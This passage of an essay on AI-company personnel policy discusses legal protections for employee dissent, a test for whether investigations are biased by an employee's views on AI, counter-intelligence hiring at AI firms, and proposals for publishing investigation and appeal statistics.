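California law sets a minimum for most of the leading AI companies. Its Labor Code forbids employers to control employees' political activities or affiliations, or to threaten them with dismissal to make them take or avoid a political position. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that "political activity" includes supporting a cause as well as a party or candidate. Signing an open letter that asks the US government to help control the pace of AI research very probably qualifies. The law doesn't protect an employee who attaches a confidential document to the letter. Many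 other states give private-sector employees no such protection, so a company with offices in several states would do better to apply the Californian standard everywhere.

The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects religious belief and practice. The agency that enforces it extends this protection to moral convictions held as strongly as a traditional faith, but not to purely political or economic philosophies. Blake Lemoine, a self-described mystic priest, could have argued that his belief in LaMDA's sentience was religious. Google could still have forbidden him to publish its documents, as long as it enforced the same rule against everyone else. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, an employer that refuses to accommodate a religious practice must show that the accommodation would substantially burden its business. An engineer who objects on religious grounds to deleting a model might therefore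 ask for other work, and the company should consider the request seriously before refusing.

### Reversing the belief

A company can stay within the law and still be unfair, for example by investigating a critic for a minor breach that it would overlook in a supporter. A simple test is whether the company would flag the same act if the belief behind it were the opposite. Suppose one researcher, who thinks AI is moving too fast, describes an unreleased method to an outside safety group, and another, who thinks AI is moving too slowly, describes the same method to an investor. If the company would treat only the first disclosure as a breach, it is judging the researcher's opinion.

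The test works for the other motives too. A company should treat copying weights for the Pentagon without permission as the same violation of its rules as copying them for Beijing, though the harm and the criminal charges may differ. A manager who takes a confidential safety report home to defend a release breaks the same rule as an engineer who takes it home to criticise the release.

Managers are poor judges of how they would have reacted to the same conduct from someone with different views, so a company could test them. It could write two versions of an invented case that differ only in whether the employee is a safety campaigner or an AI enthusiast, give each version to half of its reviewers and compare their decisions. If 12 of 20 reviewers recommend cutting off the campaigner's access and only five of 20 recommend it for the enthusiast, the employee's views are probably influencing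 the decisions. The company can run this test without recording what its real employees believe.

A rule can pass the test and still mainly restrict people on one side. A ban on all contact with outside evaluators applies to all staff, whatever they think of the company, but only safety staff normally have reason to talk to evaluators. The company therefore also needs to ask whom a rule will mainly restrict and whether a narrower one would protect the same secrets. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it has treated similar breaches by staff with other views, so the dismissals there don't show whether it would pass the test.

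### What AI companies do now

AI companies are hiring more people to catch spies but have explained little about what those people look for. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that the workforce data firm Revelio Labs counted 33 counter-intelligence hires at Anthropic in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16. Anthropic's 56 hires over three years equal about 1% of the staff it had on LinkedIn in the summer. These figures count hires rather than current staff, and Revelio judges from job descriptions which hires to include.

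An OpenAI advertisement for a senior security investigator listed counter-intelligence as a key skill. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the security firm Control Risks, says in *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, that companies value people with this skill for spotting employees who steal trade secrets and outsiders who try to blackmail or coerce staff. She also trains executives to recognise when a spy stages a chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counter-intelligence operative, told *Fortune* that executives should learn to notice relationships that move unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and requests for secrecy. These warning signs are all conduct, so recognising them doesn't require knowing the executive's politics.

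Training may not be enough for people at the top. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. China has denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think that company secrets were compromised. The recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do in private. A programme isn't neutral either if it questions an engineer about an undeclared tie but can't question her chief executive, who usually knows more secrets.

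Some companies now limit what any one person can see or overhear in their offices. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit the building where its superintelligence laboratory works. These barriers apply to employees regardless of what they believe. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees, and says that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In a filing with US financial regulators, it warned of applicants with false identities, and of states and competitors that might put pressure on staff after they join. A company can check an applicant's identity without examining her opinions. But former intelligence staff are used to a clearance system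 in which any doubt counts against the employee, and they may apply the same standard unless the company gives them a different one.

The companies have published less about how they protect dissent. OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic's safety policy has offered staff an anonymous way to report company violations of it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to give the staff it covers an anonymous internal reporting channel, to send monthly updates to each person who reports a danger, and to inform directors and officers at least quarterly. These measures do more for someone who wants to report the company than for someone the company has begun to investigate.

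No leading AI company appears to have published what conduct triggers an internal investigation, how many employees it has investigated or whether they can appeal. A company could release yearly totals of alerts, access restrictions and successful appeals without helping a thief. If it reported 250 alerts, four restrictions and one successful appeal, staff could see that most alerts end in a conversation rather than a restriction. If no appeal ever succeeded, staff would have reason to ask who decides appeals.
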